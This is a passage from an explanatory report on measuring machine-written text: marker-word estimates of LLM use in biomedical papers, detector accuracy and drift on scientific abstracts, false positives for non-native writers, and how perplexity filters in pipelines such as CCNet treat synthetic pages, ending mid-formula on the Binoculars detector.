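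This minimum was about 5 percent for the United Kingdom and about 20 percent for China and South Korea. Kobak and colleagues caution that native speakers may use models just as often but be better at noticing and deleting unnatural words.

The method needs a clean reference, here the abstracts of 2021 and 2022, and an assumption about how human writing would have changed afterwards. It needs no samples of model output, unlike estimates that treat a collection as a mixture of human and synthetic word distributions.

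### From a lower bound to 89 percent

An update by the same group reaches much higher figures. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analysed the full text of 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025. They projected word use from the trend between 2018 and 2022, and replaced the simple gap with a tighter bound:

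share of papers with model help ≥ (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

This is the correction that Visokay and colleagues applied to detector flags, with a marker word as the detector and its expected share replacing the false-positive rate. The sensitivity is unknown, so Holzwarth and colleagues set it to its maximum, 1. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts, against an expected 33 percent. Dividing the 17-point gap by 0.67 (1 minus the expected share) gives the tighter bound of 25 percent.

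They then looked for the set of words that gave the highest bound. This set was usually so broad that nearly every paper contained at least one of its words. A sensitivity of 1 is then close to the truth, so the team treated the bound as an estimate. They estimated that 68 percent of abstracts and 89 percent of full papers from December 2025 showed signs of model use. The figure for full papers is higher partly because one edited passage anywhere in a paper is enough to count it. For random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68 percent in discussion sections and 32 percent in methods sections.

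Holzwarth and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within 2 percentage points. But they gave the procedure the correct human word frequencies, so the test could not show what happens when the projection is wrong.

The projection matters a great deal with such a broad set of words. In a version of the analysis with one fixed set, 95 percent of the papers from 2025 contained at least one marker word, and the estimate was 68 percent, which implies an expected share of about 84 percent. Small errors in that figure change the result considerably:

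| Human-written papers that would contain a marker word in 2025 | Estimated share of papers with model help |
|---|---|
| 80% | 75% |
| 84% | 69% |
| 88% | 58% |
| 90% | 50% |

If people have picked up model vocabulary in their own writing, the published estimate is too high and the true figure is further down the table. If people who write without a model now avoid the marker words, the estimate is too low and the true figure is further up. The estimate is also too low if authors delete the marker words from a model's draft, because the edited papers then look human-written.

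### People who adopt the words

A "delve" in a 2025 paper may come from the author or from a chatbot, so it is hard to tell from writing whether people have adopted chatbots' words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore studied speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. They have since expanded the study to 824,634 podcast episodes, running to April 2026, that a classifier judged to be unscripted. To estimate how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words whose use had followed a similar path before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology episodes than estimated. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, although the increase was clear for only 13.

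The team also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms for each thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other word 23 percent of the time, and only 15 had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The experiment was a single session, so it doesn't show how long the habit lasts.

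A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), compared word use before and after 2022 in 22 million words from 17 podcasts. Of 20 words associated with language models, 14 became more common, five of them significantly, while synonyms showed no overall change. But "crucial" and "realm" became significantly rarer.

People do seem to adopt some of this vocabulary, so the true expected share is probably somewhat higher than the projection. But the changes in speech are far smaller than those in scientific writing. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) report that "delve" went from 0.58 to 8.50 uses per million words in PubMed between 2020 and 2024, almost a fifteenfold increase. Some words even became more common in writing but less common in speech. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*,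 Kousha and Thelwall (2025) found forms of "underscore" in about 20 percent of open-access biomedical papers in 2024, up from 3.6 percent in 2022, while Yakura and colleagues found that podcasters used the word less. Human adoption can hardly explain much of the excess in such words.

The case is weaker for very common words. The share of abstracts with "these" was only about 50 percent higher than expected. Yakura and colleagues found peak increases of about that size for the words ChatGPT favours most, but they left the most common function words out of their analysis. Holzwarth and colleagues' broad sets rely on common words, so adoption could matter more for the 89 percent estimate than for the original 13.5 percent.

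The podcasts also provide some evidence, at least for speech, of human usage after 2021, which Speer doubted anyone had. Words such as "pandemic" and "vaccine" surged in 2020 and 2021 and then declined, while "prompt" and "GPU" became more common. A list that stops in 2021 therefore probably overstates how common the first two words are today and understates the other two.

### People who avoid the words

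Some words became less common once they were known as signs of a chatbot. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) counted words in 1.29 million abstracts on arXiv, a server for research preprints. "Delve" and "intricate" began to decline in April 2024, just after researchers had publicly named several such words. "Significant", which Geng and Trotta had named in a paper that attracted less attention, kept rising. "Delve" later fell below its expected level in podcasts too.

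The models have changed as well. Juzek and Ward found that GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, overused "delve" less than its predecessor. Geng and Trotta argue that the first decline came too early for model changes to explain it, because OpenAI released GPT-4o only in May 2024. Both causes are plausible for the later decline. With either one, an estimate based on a fixed list of words is too low.

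Writers seem to avoid only a few conspicuous words. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14,484 common words in 2.5 million full papers from five disciplines. After 2022, 796 words surged, and only 71 rose and then dropped, including "delve", which peaked in 2024. Another 199 declined, including plain words such as "good", "show" and "happen".

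The affected words are about 7 percent of the common words Bekkerman and colleagues tested. The researchers call the affected vocabulary negligible because the papers they studied contain tens of millions of different words. Most of those words must be extremely rare, so the comparison is misleading for anyone building a frequency list.

Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear whether adoption or avoidance is stronger, but they think both effects are small compared with direct editing. Surveys give them some support. In one from mid-2025, over 70 percent of respondents used a model to help them write, close to their estimate of 77 percent for full papers that year. The claim in their title would also hold despite a fairly large error, though the exact figure of 89 percent is much less certain. With the fixed set of words, adoption would have to raise the human share from 84 to 90 percent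 before the estimate fell to half of all papers.

### Was the web already distorted?

When the user tomthe posted Speer's announcement on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one commenter objected that search engines had spoiled the web long before, because site owners had repeated keywords and written for Google's ranking program instead of for readers. Another replied that people had at least written that spam, so it was still usable for counting words. But programs also produced some of the older spam. Commenters on Slashdot's *Project Analyzing Human Language Usage Shuts Down* (2024) pointed to software that automatically reworded articles from other sites, and to bots that reposted old forum messages.

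Speer considered the spam "manageable and often identifiable", and her averaging rule handled it fairly well. A page stuffed with "carburetor" inflates the frequency of one topical word, mostly in the web source, whose figure the rule can drop. But chatbots tend to use the same style words whatever the subject, and people use chatbots to write social media posts and encyclopedia articles as well as web pages, so the inflation can appear in several sources.

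A web archive from before 2022 was never a faithful sample of how people write, and even Speer is unsure how anyone could measure her list's accuracy. But this objection does not explain the later change. Search-engine spam was common on the web between 2013 and 2019, yet Kobak and colleagues found no word in those years whose share of abstracts exceeded its projection by more than 1 percentage point.

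## Detectors tested on scientific abstracts from 2010 to 2025

Word counts can show that a collection contains synthetic text, but a school or journal usually wants to check a single text, which requires a detector. Scientific abstracts are good for testing detectors because they have dates and archives hold huge numbers of them from before ChatGPT. The best commercial detectors wrongly flag almost none of these older abstracts, but simpler detectors trained on abstracts from one year wrongly flag many written ten years later. It is hard to check whether commercial detectors now make the same mistake with abstracts from 2025 and 2026, because that would require a collection of recent abstracts known to be human-written.

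### How a detector learns from pairs

Most detectors are supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled examples. Ren and colleagues used human abstracts from before 2022 and a model's rewrites of them, which they call mirrors. To make each mirror, the model summarised the original abstract, wrote a new one from the summary and checked the grammar. An abstract and its mirror cover the same subject, so the classifier has to separate them by wording. The team trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to score single sentences between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for flagging a sentence. Training took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

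Pangram works on the same principle, using millions of texts from dozens of kinds of writing. Its developers also look for texts that are hard for the classifier to label, add similar ones to the training set, and repeat the process.

When the synthetic sentences came from the same model as the training examples, Ren and colleagues' classifiers nearly always caught more than 89 percent of them, although the researchers themselves found it difficult to tell them from human-written ones.

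### Estimating a share from adjectives

Someone who only wants to know how much of a collection is synthetic can skip the judgment on each text. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, treat the whole collection as a mixture:

(1 − α)P + αQ

P is the distribution of human text, Q is the distribution of model text, and α is the unknown synthetic share. The method looks for the α that makes the observed sentences x₁ to xₙ most probable, which means maximising

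log-likelihood(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)]

Nobody can list the probability of every possible sentence, so the team recorded only which adjectives a sentence contains, and measured how often each adjective occurs in human sentences and in model sentences. P(x) is the product of the human rates for the adjectives present, multiplied by one minus the human rate for each absent adjective. Q(x) is the same calculation with the model rates. Adjectives don't occur independently of one another, but treating them as if they did reduces the computation needed.

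With a single adjective, the best α is easy to calculate by hand. Suppose "intricate" occurs in 1 percent of human sentences and 11 percent of model sentences. If 2 percent of the sentences in a new collection contain it, the best α is 0.10, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. This is the prevalence correction used on web pages, with a word in place of the detector. With hundreds of adjectives, a computer searches for the best α.

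Liang and colleagues applied the method to peer reviews at AI conferences. For P they used about 40,000 ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022, and for Q they used reviews written by a model. On test mixtures with a known synthetic share of up to 25 percent, the estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the truth. The estimated share of sentences that a model had written or substantially changed rose from 1.6 percent at ICLR 2023, whose reviewers finished before ChatGPT came out, to 10.6 percent a year later. At EMNLP 2023 it was 16.9 percent. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant rise.

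Reviews that a model had only proofread barely changed the estimate, α, while reviews that it had expanded from a reviewer's notes counted almost fully toward it. A high α therefore doesn't mean that the reviews' ideas came from a chatbot.

Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, applies the method beyond peer review, to scientific papers, consumer complaints, job advertisements, and press releases from companies and the United Nations. An error in the method would therefore affect many published estimates.

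### Ten years of drift

Ren and colleagues wanted to know what happens as the human examples age, but they had no verified human abstracts from recent years to test on. So they pretended that language models had spread in 2010, trained on human abstracts from that year and their mirrors, and tested on later abstracts. The estimate was 2.3 percent for human abstracts from 2010 and 15.1 percent for abstracts from 2020, when almost no scientist used a language model to write. The error therefore grew by about 13 points over ten years.

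The DistilBERT classifier had the same problem. It wrongly flagged 14.1 percent of human sentences from 2010 and 26.6 percent of those from 2020.

If scientists take up a new subject that calls for "intricate" more often, and the word's rate in human sentences rises from 1 to 2 percent, the method again returns an α of 0.10, even though none of the text is synthetic. The equation contains only the old human rate and the model rate, so the method treats any shift towards the model rate as machine writing.

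Most new topic words don't distort α. If "neural" is equally common in the originals and their mirrors, it has no influence on α, however popular it becomes. The distortion comes from words that are more common in the mirrors than in the originals and that later authors also use more. There are probably many of these, because the models that wrote the mirrors were trained on text published long after 2010. A mirror of a 2010 abstract may well contain phrasing that only became common around 2018, and a classifier trained on it will tend to mistake newer writing for machine writing. Ren and colleagues didn't separate changes of subject from changes of style, so this explanation remains untested.

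Liang and colleagues removed technical keywords from their word list and named changing topics as a remaining source of error. Their estimates are fairly reliable, since the method put the AI-written share at only 1.6 to 2.4 percent for reviews from just before ChatGPT. Their human examples came from 2018 to 2022, so the newest were only a year or two older than the reviews they studied. A study of 2026 abstracts that takes its human examples from 2020 is more exposed to error from changing topics.

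Drift may already be affecting detectors. Ren and colleagues also trained classifiers on abstracts from 2020 and ran them on abstracts from 2023 and 2025. The rise in model use they estimated was more than three times the rise estimated by a method designed to cope with drift. Pangram's estimate was close to the lower one, which suggests that a large commercial detector can handle this much drift, though nobody knows the true figure.

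### GPT-5.4 and other unfamiliar models

Model output changes too. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues had it rewrite 100 abstracts from 2010 and ran the rewrites through Pangram 3.2, which labelled only 34 percent of them as AI-written or AI-assisted. The same version detected text from older models almost perfectly and classified all 100 originals correctly. After an update in May 2026, Pangram detected far more of the GPT-5.4 abstracts.

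With 100 abstracts, the margin of error is about 9 points, so the drop was real for these texts. It is less clear how far it extends to other texts. Pangram reported catching 99.5 percent of GPT-5.4 text at about the same time, and Ren and colleagues suggest that the length of their texts or the unusual prompt might explain the difference. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the pages that AI search engines cite, found that Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, caught all 200 texts from GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

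Smaller detectors show the same weakness more clearly. A classifier that Ren and colleagues trained on text from Meta's Llama 3.3 caught only 55 percent of sentences from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Classifiers transferred better between models of the same family, such as Google's Gemini. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Czech, where a detector trained on GPT-4o missed 1 percent of texts by the smaller GPT-4o-mini and 27 percent of those by Llama 3.1.

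Developers can fix this kind of failure within weeks or months because they can generate as many examples from a new model as they like, but they have no such way to get new human writing. People also rewrite synthetic text to escape detection, which lowers detection rates further.

### How good any detector can be

If people and models wrote in exactly the same way, no detector could work. Ren and colleagues state the general limit, which uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of human texts and the share of synthetic texts that a detector classifies correctly:

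balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

TV is the total variation distance between the human and synthetic distributions. It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible texts, between the probability that a human text falls into the set and the probability that a synthetic one does. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

To prove this, let S be the set of texts that a detector calls human, and let H(S) and G(S) be the fractions of human and synthetic texts that fall in S. The detector is right about H(S) of the human texts and 1 − G(S) of the synthetic ones. The average of these two rates is ½ + ½(H(S) − G(S)), and H(S) − G(S) can't exceed TV.

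Suppose 70 percent of human sentences and 30 percent of model sentences are short, and the two kinds of writing don't differ in any other way. Then the total variation distance (TV) is 0.4 and the limit on accuracy is 0.70. A detector that labels every short sentence human and every long one model-written reaches this limit, because it classifies 70 percent of each kind correctly. More training data could not improve its accuracy.

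Longer texts are easier to classify. If an abstract has nine sentences whose lengths vary independently, a detector that goes by the majority of sentences is right about 90 percent of the time. This is one reason developers set a minimum length.

The limit doesn't explain the errors on abstracts from 2020. Ren and colleagues separated human and synthetic sentences almost perfectly when they had the right kind of training examples, so TV must still be high. The limit describes the best possible detector for two distributions, and a detector trained on the wrong examples can do far worse. Many boundaries perfectly separate the human and synthetic texts in a training set, and some of them put the next model's output on the human side.

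The limit would begin to matter if human and model writing converged. In *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, Geng and Poibeau (2025) expect the gap to narrow as people pick up writing habits from models, but not to close completely.

### Test-time adaptation

Ren and colleagues' remedy is test-time adaptation, in which the detector learns from the texts it is about to classify. These texts are unlabeled, but there are many of them, and texts from the same model tend to resemble one another.

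Suppose a journal receives 1,000 abstracts, of which people wrote 600 and an unfamiliar model wrote 400. The journal also has a trusted collection of abstracts it knows people wrote. The method searches for a classifier that accepts every trusted abstract as human and as few as possible of the 1,000 new ones. Rejecting any of the 600 would mean also rejecting trusted abstracts that resemble them, so the best classifier accepts all 600 and rejects the 400 if anything in their wording sets them apart. The journal doesn't need to know in advance how many of the new abstracts are human.

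When human writing has changed, the roles are reversed. The trusted examples are now synthetic texts, which the developer produces with current models. The classifier must flag all of these and as few as possible of the unlabelled texts, and the texts left unflagged should be the current human writing. Ren and colleagues tested this with their abstracts from 2010 and 2020:

| Method | Human sentences from 2010 wrongly flagged | Human sentences from 2020 wrongly flagged |
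|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier trained on 2010 abstracts | 14.1% | 26.6% |
| Test-time adaptation, no labelled human examples | 9.8% | 10.2% |
| Test-time adaptation plus human examples from 2010 | 8.9% | 14.1% |

The method that used no labelled human text drifted least, and adding the outdated human examples brought back some of the drift. But without them, the method was worse than the ordinary classifier at catching synthetic text. An error rate of 10 percent per sentence would also be far too high for accusing anyone. These are small research classifiers, so the comparison between them matters more than their absolute error rates.

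The method assumes that the trusted class has not changed, that some classifier can still separate the two classes, and that the unlabelled texts come from the same population as the texts being judged. It also needs a batch of texts to compare, so a teacher could not use it on a single suspicious essay. A batch of essays from a dozen different tools might not contain enough of any one style.

Ren and colleagues didn't test what happens when human and model writing change at the same time, as they have since 2022. Their results on RAID, a public benchmark, also show that a change of genre can make detection much worse. In five tests that used different genres for training and testing, such as abstracts and news, test-time adaptation recognised between 13 and 67 percent of the human texts, while the ordinary classifier recognised 10 to 24 percent.

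### Confirmed false positives on academic writing

When a detector flags a text from before ChatGPT, the flag is almost certainly an error, as it is for the control crawls from Common Crawl. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and neither detector flagged any. Both also flagged none of the 200 human texts from before 2022 in *Synthetic Sources?*, some of which were abstracts.

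Free detectors do much worse. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used records from a company that edits English manuscripts for non-native speakers, where one of the three works. They had 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022, in the author's version and in the version corrected by a human editor. Most were academic texts or application essays. The 13 openly available detectors they tested wrongly flagged anything from 0 to 100 percent of the authors' versions:

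| Detector | Author's version flagged | Edited version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The extreme figures are partly an artefact, because Park and colleagues converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the threshold for all of them. A detector that flagged every document might have been useful with a better threshold.

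The effect of editing is more informative, because the author and the content stay the same. A human editor's corrections made MAGE, a trained classifier, less likely to flag a text, but made Fast-DetectGPT, which uses word probabilities, more likely to flag it. The paper's tables give different sizes for these two shifts but the same directions. Such detectors evidently respond to how polished a text is as well as to its origin.

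A Czech study by Al Ali and colleagues found that a change of genre can greatly increase a detector's false positives. They trained a simple word-frequency detector on newspapers, magazines and books from 2009 to 2019, with a GPT-4o counterpart for each text. It wrongly flagged 1 percent of new human texts of the same kind, but 80.2 percent of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021. A commercial detector, Plagramme, flagged 4 percent of a sample of the same abstracts.

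Their second detector, a fine-tuned language model, correctly classified 71.6 percent of essays by Czech schoolchildren, but its accuracy fell to 42.4 percent when the team replaced a special space character in the files with an ordinary one. The special character didn't occur in the training texts, and the team suspects that the detector had learned to classify anything rare as human.

### Non-native writers

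The best-known criticism of detectors is that they penalise people who write in a second language. It comes from a 2023 study, now a chapter of Liang's dissertation, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged as machine-written an average of 61.3 percent of 91 English test essays by Chinese students, but only 5.1 percent of essays by American eighth-graders. The Chinese students used a narrower vocabulary, which made their essays more predictable, and many detectors at the time used predictability as a sign of machine writing.

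Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme on the same essays two years later. It flagged 23.1 percent of the Chinese students' essays and none of the American ones, so the gap had shrunk but was still large. They found no consistent gap in Czech with any of their three detectors. Czech has complicated word endings, so learners make many grammatical errors, which make their text less predictable. Any bias therefore depends on the language as well as the detector.

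Length may also matter, since many abstracts are under 300 words. Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, reported a significant gap only for texts below its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

### Flags on recent abstracts

Karr and colleagues also collected 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 14.9 percent of them and GPTZero flagged 8.9 percent. Nobody knows which authors had used a model, so these flags can't be counted as false positives. Many are probably correct, because Kobak and colleagues estimated that at least 13.5 percent of biomedical abstracts in 2024 were written with the help of a model.

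The rates differ greatly between fields. To see whether the detector is simply less sensitive in some of them, one can use the abstracts that Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash reword. The last column below divides the first figure by the second, which is the usual correction with a false-positive rate of zero:

| Field | Pangram flags, published abstracts 2023–25 | Pangram flags, same abstracts reworded by a model | Implied share |
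|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% | 73.7% | 2.8% |
| Computer science | 9.6% | 69.9% | 13.7% |
| Political science | 24.1% | 86.1% | 28.0% |
| Theology | 26.6% | 92.4% | 28.8% |

Differences in sensitivity explain little of the gap between fields. The usual style of theological writing cannot be the cause either, since Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Either theologians and political scientists now use models more than chemists do, or their own writing has moved towards the style that the detector flags.

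Some other evidence counts against the first explanation. According to *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), a study that applied the mixture method to 950,000 papers from 2020 to 2024 found the fastest growth in computer science. But that study covered different fields and mostly earlier years, and Karr and colleagues' recent sample has fewer than 100 abstracts per field, so the flags alone can't show whether the first explanation is right.

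### Human work that a model has polished

Many authors write a text themselves and then ask a chatbot to improve the language. When Karr and colleagues had Gemini do this to the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram flagged 64.4 percent of the results and GPTZero flagged 37.6 percent. For the recent abstracts, the figures were 80.1 and 48.5 percent. Karr and colleagues treat these flags as a risk to honest authors, but they asked Gemini for better prose that sounds more human, which allows much more than correcting grammar.

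Wang, Jairath and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to polish short letters from a dermatology journal. In a later reply, *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"*, three of the researchers, Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), say that detectors flagged 75 to 85 percent of the polished letters, regardless of the year or the authors' language background. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, point out that the detectors had classed 97 to 100 percent of the originals as human, and that only 15 to 25 percent of the polished letters were flagged with high confidence. They also object to counting everyone at an American institution as a native English speaker, since many of them grew up elsewhere.

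The risk that a detector will flag a human-written abstract can also depend on which chatbot the author used to improve it. In Pratama's *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (2025), GPTZero gave human abstracts an average AI probability of 55.5 percent after Gemini 2.0 Pro had improved them, and 19.8 percent after ChatGPT o1 had.

Whether a flag on an abstract polished by a model is an error depends on what the detector is supposed to find. Geng and Poibeau observe that researchers have no agreed definition of model-generated text, and that detectors learn from only part of what models can produce, mostly answers to simple, direct prompts. Most of these flags are right if the detector is meant to find wording chosen by a model, but wrong if it is meant to find abstracts whose authors didn't do the research and write the first version themselves.

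### What the developers claim

Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives an overall false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000. In the company's own tests, the rate was 0.001 percent for scientific abstracts, 0.004 percent for academic essays and 0.23 percent for recipes. For Pangram 4, released in July 2026, the published rate is 0.0041 percent, or one in about 24,000. Kharisma (2026), in *Pangram 4 review*, notes that this rate applies to long English texts in complete sentences. Turnitin advertises a rate of about 1 in 200, according to Pangram, its competitor. A university that marks 50,000 human-written essays a year would falsely flag 250 of them at a rate of 1 in 200, and five at 1 in 10,000.

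Independent tests broadly support the claims for Pangram. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that its error rates were near zero, while a free detector wrongly flagged up to 78 percent of human texts in one genre. The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals* lists their 1,992 human passages as reviews, blog posts, news, novels and résumés, so the test included no academic writing. Epoch AI, a research institute, included scientific texts in its test, and Pangram flagged none of the 495 human passages. In the largest outside check, by Visokay and colleagues, Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from before 2022, about 1 in 10,000.

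The outside tests on abstracts are too small to confirm the company's figure. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.001 percent would be expected to make no errors in 306 human abstracts, but a detector with a rate of almost 1 percent could also make none. Confirming 0.001 percent would take about 300,000 human abstracts with no false flags.

The low false positive rates also apply only to the strictest label. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed" as well as "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives for the "AI" label. When it also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold. A university that treats every "mixed" verdict as suspicious can't rely on the advertised rate.

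Pangram's low false-positive rate may also depend on the age of the human texts. The detector was trained on writing from the same period as the 2013 to 2015 abstracts, possibly including some of those abstracts. If its false-positive rate on current human abstracts were 1 percent instead of 0.001 percent, it would wrongly flag 10,000 in every million instead of 10, and no existing test on academic writing would have revealed this. An increase as large as the drift in Ren and colleagues' small classifiers is unlikely, because it would probably have made Pangram's estimates for 2023 and 2025 much higher than those from test-time adaptation. But an increase to 1 percent would barely affect that comparison.

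## Perplexity filters: when predictable text is taken for good text

Developers use perplexity filters to remove junk pages when they turn a web crawl into a training corpus. These filters are more likely to keep predictable text, and language models write very predictable text. The filters therefore probably keep most synthetic pages and may even keep them at a higher rate than human ones. But no study seems to have measured this on a real crawl, and results from web pages suggest that the effect is weaker than laboratory figures imply.

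### How CCNet sorts pages

CCNet, the pipeline that Wenzek and colleagues built at Facebook in 2019, processes one Common Crawl snapshot at a time. The February 2019 snapshot had about 3 billion pages. CCNet first removes paragraphs that recur across pages, such as menus and cookie warnings. These repeated paragraphs make up 70 percent of the text. A classifier then identifies each page's language, and CCNet discards pages whose language is unclear.

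The small Wikipedia models that score the pages, one per language, are 5-gram models, which estimate the probability of a token from the four tokens before it, essentially by counting. If "was born in the" occurs 10,000 times in Wikipedia and "village" follows it 600 times, the estimated probability of "village" is about 6 percent. Most possible sequences of five tokens never occur in Wikipedia, so the models also use counts of shorter sequences.

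CCNet sorts the text in each language by perplexity into three equal parts, called the head (the lowest perplexity), the middle and the tail. The cut-offs differ between languages, partly because the models were trained on very different amounts of Wikipedia text. The English model had about 45 times as much as the Gujarati one.

The filter was meant to identify pages that survive the earlier steps but are still of little use, such as long lists of keywords, which get a high perplexity. It worked well. Wenzek and colleagues trained word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers, on each part of the English data. On a test of word analogies, embeddings from the head scored 77.9, those from the middle 74.2 and those from the tail 62.0. In 2019, people had written nearly all the fluent prose on the web, so a filter that could tell prose from junk was enough.

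Later corpora adopted the method. RedPajama, a large open collection of training text, includes Common Crawl pages processed with CCNet and keeps CCNet's labels (Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues, 2025, *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*). The effect on a corpus depends on which of the three parts a developer keeps.

### Why model output scores low

A language model writes by choosing tokens to which it gives a high probability, and perplexity is low when a text consists of such tokens. Suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the same choice comes up again and again in a text. The perplexity of the text then depends on how the writer chooses:

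| How the writer chooses the next word | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Always the likeliest word | 1.67 |
| Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 | 1.98 |
| Sampling with the model's own probabilities | 2.45 |
| All three words equally often | 3.82 |

The temperature setting controls how much likely words dominate. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which raises the share of the most likely word from 60 to 78 percent. Many applications use a temperature below 1 or exclude very unlikely words. Later training tends to narrow the choice further, because it rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. A human writer doesn't follow the model's probabilities, and uses the third most likely word more often than the model would.

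*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) reports a median perplexity of 2.9 for news articles written by a model and 8.9 for ordinary news articles, so a typical token had a probability of about 0.34 in the model's articles and 0.11 in the ordinary ones. But the model that wrote the articles also calculated these scores, which probably exaggerates the gap. Its articles would be less predictable to another model, though perhaps not by much, since most language models have a similar design and learn from similar web text.

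Perplexity filters can still remove machine text that isn't fluent. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) includes a test of Nepenthes, a program that traps AI crawlers in an endless supply of nonsense pages. It generates them with a Markov chain, which picks each word according to what tends to follow the words just before it. After the researchers removed the HTML code, only about 1 percent of the pages passed a perplexity filter. With the code left in, 68.1 percent passed when the Markov chain was trained on books, and 23.4 percent when it was trained on web text. HTML tags are so predictable that they let these pages pass despite the nonsense between the tags. The filter therefore rejects incoherent text fairly reliably, but it can pass a bad page that is predictable for some other reason.

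### From news articles to a Wikipedia filter

Lu and Zhang's figures don't transfer directly to CCNet because they used a neural language model, which can use thousands of preceding tokens and is trained on many kinds of writing. CCNet's models use only the previous four tokens and were trained only on Wikipedia. A chatbot's explanation of how a boiler works may resemble an encyclopedia article closely enough to land in the head, but a sales page it writes for a plumber might not, since Wikipedia contains few sentences like "Call our friendly team today". Much of the synthetic text on the web is on small commercial sites, so a fair amount of it could end up in the middle or the tail.

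The closest thing to a direct test of a 5-gram filter is *BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025). The team generated about 540 billion tokens of training text in ten Indian languages and ran it through several quality checks, including a 5-gram perplexity filter. The filter's default cut-off was the 80th percentile of scores on a set of validation texts, so a fifth of those texts would have failed. Yet all the checks together discarded only 1.45 to 4.80 percent of the synthetic text, depending on the generation method.

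The synthetic text therefore seems to have passed more easily than the validation texts would have. This would be expected if such filters favour model output, but Manoj and colleagues had, unusually, trained theirs partly on synthetic text, along with Wikipedia and web pages, so it had already learned some of the phrasing it would later score. They also wanted to keep good synthetic text, and they report no comparison with human web pages that went through the same checks.

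The effect on a whole corpus has to be inferred, and it depends on how strict the filter is. If p is the synthetic share before filtering, and the filter keeps a fraction s of the synthetic pages and h of the human ones, then:

synthetic share after filtering = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × h)

The following examples start from a crawl in which 24 percent of the pages are synthetic, close to the estimate for August 2026. The retention rates are invented:

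| Filter | Synthetic pages kept | Human pages kept | Synthetic share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes only the worst pages | 95% | 80% | 27% |
| Keeps the best third, with no preference | 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Keeps the best third, and synthetic pages are twice as likely to be in it | 54% | 27% | 39% |

A lenient filter can't raise the synthetic share much. Even if it kept every synthetic page and 80 percent of the human ones, the share would rise only to 28 percent. A developer who keeps only the head, the pages with the lowest perplexity, takes a greater risk, because even a moderate bias toward synthetic pages then raises their share a lot. But if Wikipedia-trained models score sales copy badly, keeping only the head could lower the synthetic share.

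### Binoculars and the capybara problem

Low perplexity is an unreliable sign of machine writing, because perplexity also depends on the subject of the text. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely occur together, so a model that hasn't seen the request assigns the text a high perplexity, which makes it look human-written.

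Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by comparing the text's perplexity with a baseline called cross-perplexity:

Binoculars score = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

The log perplexity is the logarithm of the text's ordinary perplexity. For the log cross-perplexity, two closely related models each assign probabilities to every token in the vocabulary at each point in the text. With L points, v standing for each possible token, and p₁ and p₂ for the two models' probabilities:

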